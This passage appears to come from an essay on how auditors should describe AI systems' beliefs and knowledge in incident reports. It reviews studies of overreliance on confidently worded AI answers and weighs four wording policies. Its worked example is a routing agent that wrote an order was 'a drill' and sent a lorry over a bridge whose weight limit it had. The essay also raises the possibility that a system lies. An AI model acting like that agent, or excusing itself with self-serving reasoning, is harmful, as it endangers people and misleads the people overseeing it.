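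People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions across different levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. But people were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the model's confidence would be higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates would be higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

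In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. Firmer wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answers, even though the longer explanations didn't help them spot mistakes. An auditor's long attribution may likewise convince readers merely because it is long.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because few people knew enough to correct the model.

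A model's wording can mislead people even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 of them right. If it writes "The answer is X" every time, users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on about 65% of the strongly worded answers. On a different set of questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Leaving out words of certainty may not reduce reliance, because earlier research cited in the paper found that people relied even more on plain answers. People were also more likely to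 rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so a literal Japanese translation of "the agent probably believed" may sound more confident than the original.

People can misunderstand confidence percentages too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about them. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence had a small effect on how people saw a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was correct.

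In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), high certainty in an AI system also raised people's confidence in their own decisions by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

Telling people about uncertainty doesn't always improve their judgment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making people's judgments more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them find its errors. A coarser kind of marking led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some readers may therefore treat an uncertainty figure as a substitute for checking.

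Human-like wording has less consistent effects. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites studies that link seeing AI systems as human-like with misplaced trust. But in *CompanionSim* (2026), people trusted chatbots less when the chatbots attributed reasoning to themselves.

These studies concern how chatbots present themselves, whereas Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested how other people's descriptions of AI affect readers. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. For example, the human-like text about language models stated that nobody fully understands how they "think", while the neutral one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". For 12 of 13 outcomes, including how much responsibility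 for harm people assigned to the user, the developer and the AI, the combined results favoured no effect. A further 97 people read warnings about the dangers of AI and then viewed its impact on society less positively, so a single reading can change opinions.

Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure might have a larger effect. Their texts were also general introductions to the technology, so the experiment didn't test how readers respond to an incident report, where attributing a belief to an agent gives them a possible excuse for what the agent did.

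### Four policies for choosing words

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people use an AI system to do and avoiding psychological words, which they think encourage misplaced trust and hide who is responsible. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised programmers for giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Auditors, too, should have evidence that a system understands something before they say that it does.

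Under this policy, the company would write, "We used software to plan a route, and the route crossed a bridge with too low a weight limit." This makes the company's responsibility clearer, but readers can't tell from it whether the agent had received the limit. A writer can add what the input contained and how the route changed in reruns, but saying that the agent "knew" the limit would convey the same thing in fewer words.

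Avoiding these words can also make a system's behaviour harder to predict. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who says that Gemini is confused because it "thinks" he is using one tool when he is using another. He can see at once that he should name the right tool in the prompt. The evidence about trust is mixed. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Bender, Inie and two colleagues, reports a study of 954 people in which human-like product descriptions did not increase trust overall.

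Another policy is to use the words but mark them as figurative, for example with quotation marks. This would suit someone who accepts an account based on make-believe, like the one in Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023). But Shanahan warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that people may forget such words are shorthand when the subject is a language model, even though nobody is misled by the remark that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Quotation marks also make a claim supported by 100 reruns look the same as a joke. Shanahan does accept saying that the trained weights alone "encode", "store" or "contain" knowledge, as one might say of an encyclopedia.

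Readers can misunderstand careful denials too. Shanahan had written that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, and some readers thought he was dismissing language models as mere text predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he had been asking how people use, or should use, words like "know", and that he hadn't meant "really" as a claim about what models are.

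A writer could also use Chalmers's term "quasi-belief", which adds little length and leaves open whether a model's beliefs are real. But newcomers may take the prefix to mean "fake", and the term doesn't show how strong the evidence is. It may also apply too easily. Congdon objects that even ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its user.

The remaining policy is to use the ordinary words and state the standard. Its main risk is that someone quoting the sentence will leave out the standard.

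| Policy | Length | Accuracy | What readers may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid psychological words | Short for simple events, long for explaining conduct | Safe, but may leave out what information the system had and used | That the system merely malfunctioned |
| Mark them as figurative | Almost no extra words | Hides the difference between tested and casual claims | That the writer isn't serious, or, if the marks are lost, that the claim is literal |
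| Use "quasi-belief" | One prefix and a definition | Neutral about real belief, but sets a low bar | That the belief is fake |
| Use ordinary words and state the standard | Several extra sentences | High if the tests are good | That the system has a mind like a person's, or, if the standard is lost, that the claim is beyond doubt |

Ordinary words with a stated standard seem best for incident reports and safety claims, because decisions about blame or reliance may depend on exactly what the system believed or knew. Bender and Inie's policy works better for advertising and product descriptions, which rarely need to explain a system's conduct. "Quasi-belief" is useful in philosophical papers whose readers know the term.

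### Attributing too much or too little

If the company had published "The AI believed it was a drill" after reading only the chain of thought, it would have excused the agent based solely on what the agent wrote. Readers should be suspicious when a system's own statement is the only evidence for a belief that makes the system or its developer look better. They should also notice when an attribution draws attention away from a human decision. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility seem less clear than saying a company configured, tested and deployed the system. In the lorry case, somebody at the company chose to let routes go out without a human check.

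Attributing too much to a system can also lead readers to trust its answers more than is justified. "Our agent knows the city's roads" covers thousands of propositions without giving an error rate for any of them. A claim that a system knows a whole subject, with no test or date given, is a common sign of this mistake.

Attributing too little can be just as misleading. The agent had the bridge's weight limit and could use it, but sent the lorry over the bridge anyway. "A software error produced an unsuitable route" suggests that the agent lacked the limit or failed to process it. An engineer who believed the report might improve the map data and leave the real problem alone. Readers should be suspicious of words such as "glitch" and "malfunction" if the report doesn't state what information the system had, and of a refusal to discuss belief when reruns show that the system's behaviour depends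 on that information.

This mistake can also hide deception. A system without beliefs can't lie, so a developer who rules out all talk of belief also rules out the charge that its system lied.

### When to report only the behaviour

An auditor should withhold an attribution if the logs don't show which model produced the output, or if the only evidence is one transcript and nobody can rerun the system. They should also withhold it if small changes in context reverse the result, or if the model may have been playing a role. For example, if the agent's prompt had read like the opening of a story, the agent might have written "this is a drill" as part of a role.

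Sometimes the attribution is unnecessary. A dispatcher deciding whether to check a route needs to know how often such routes are wrong, and saying that the system "believes" the route is correct doesn't add to that information.

In these cases the auditor can write, "The agent wrote that the order was a drill, and it sent the lorry over the bridge." If it matters whether the agent believed this, the report should also describe a test that would help answer that, such as rerunning the agent with a line stating that the order is real. The report should avoid "There is no evidence that the agent believed this", because the agent's own statement is some evidence, and many readers will think the sentence means that the agent didn't believe it.
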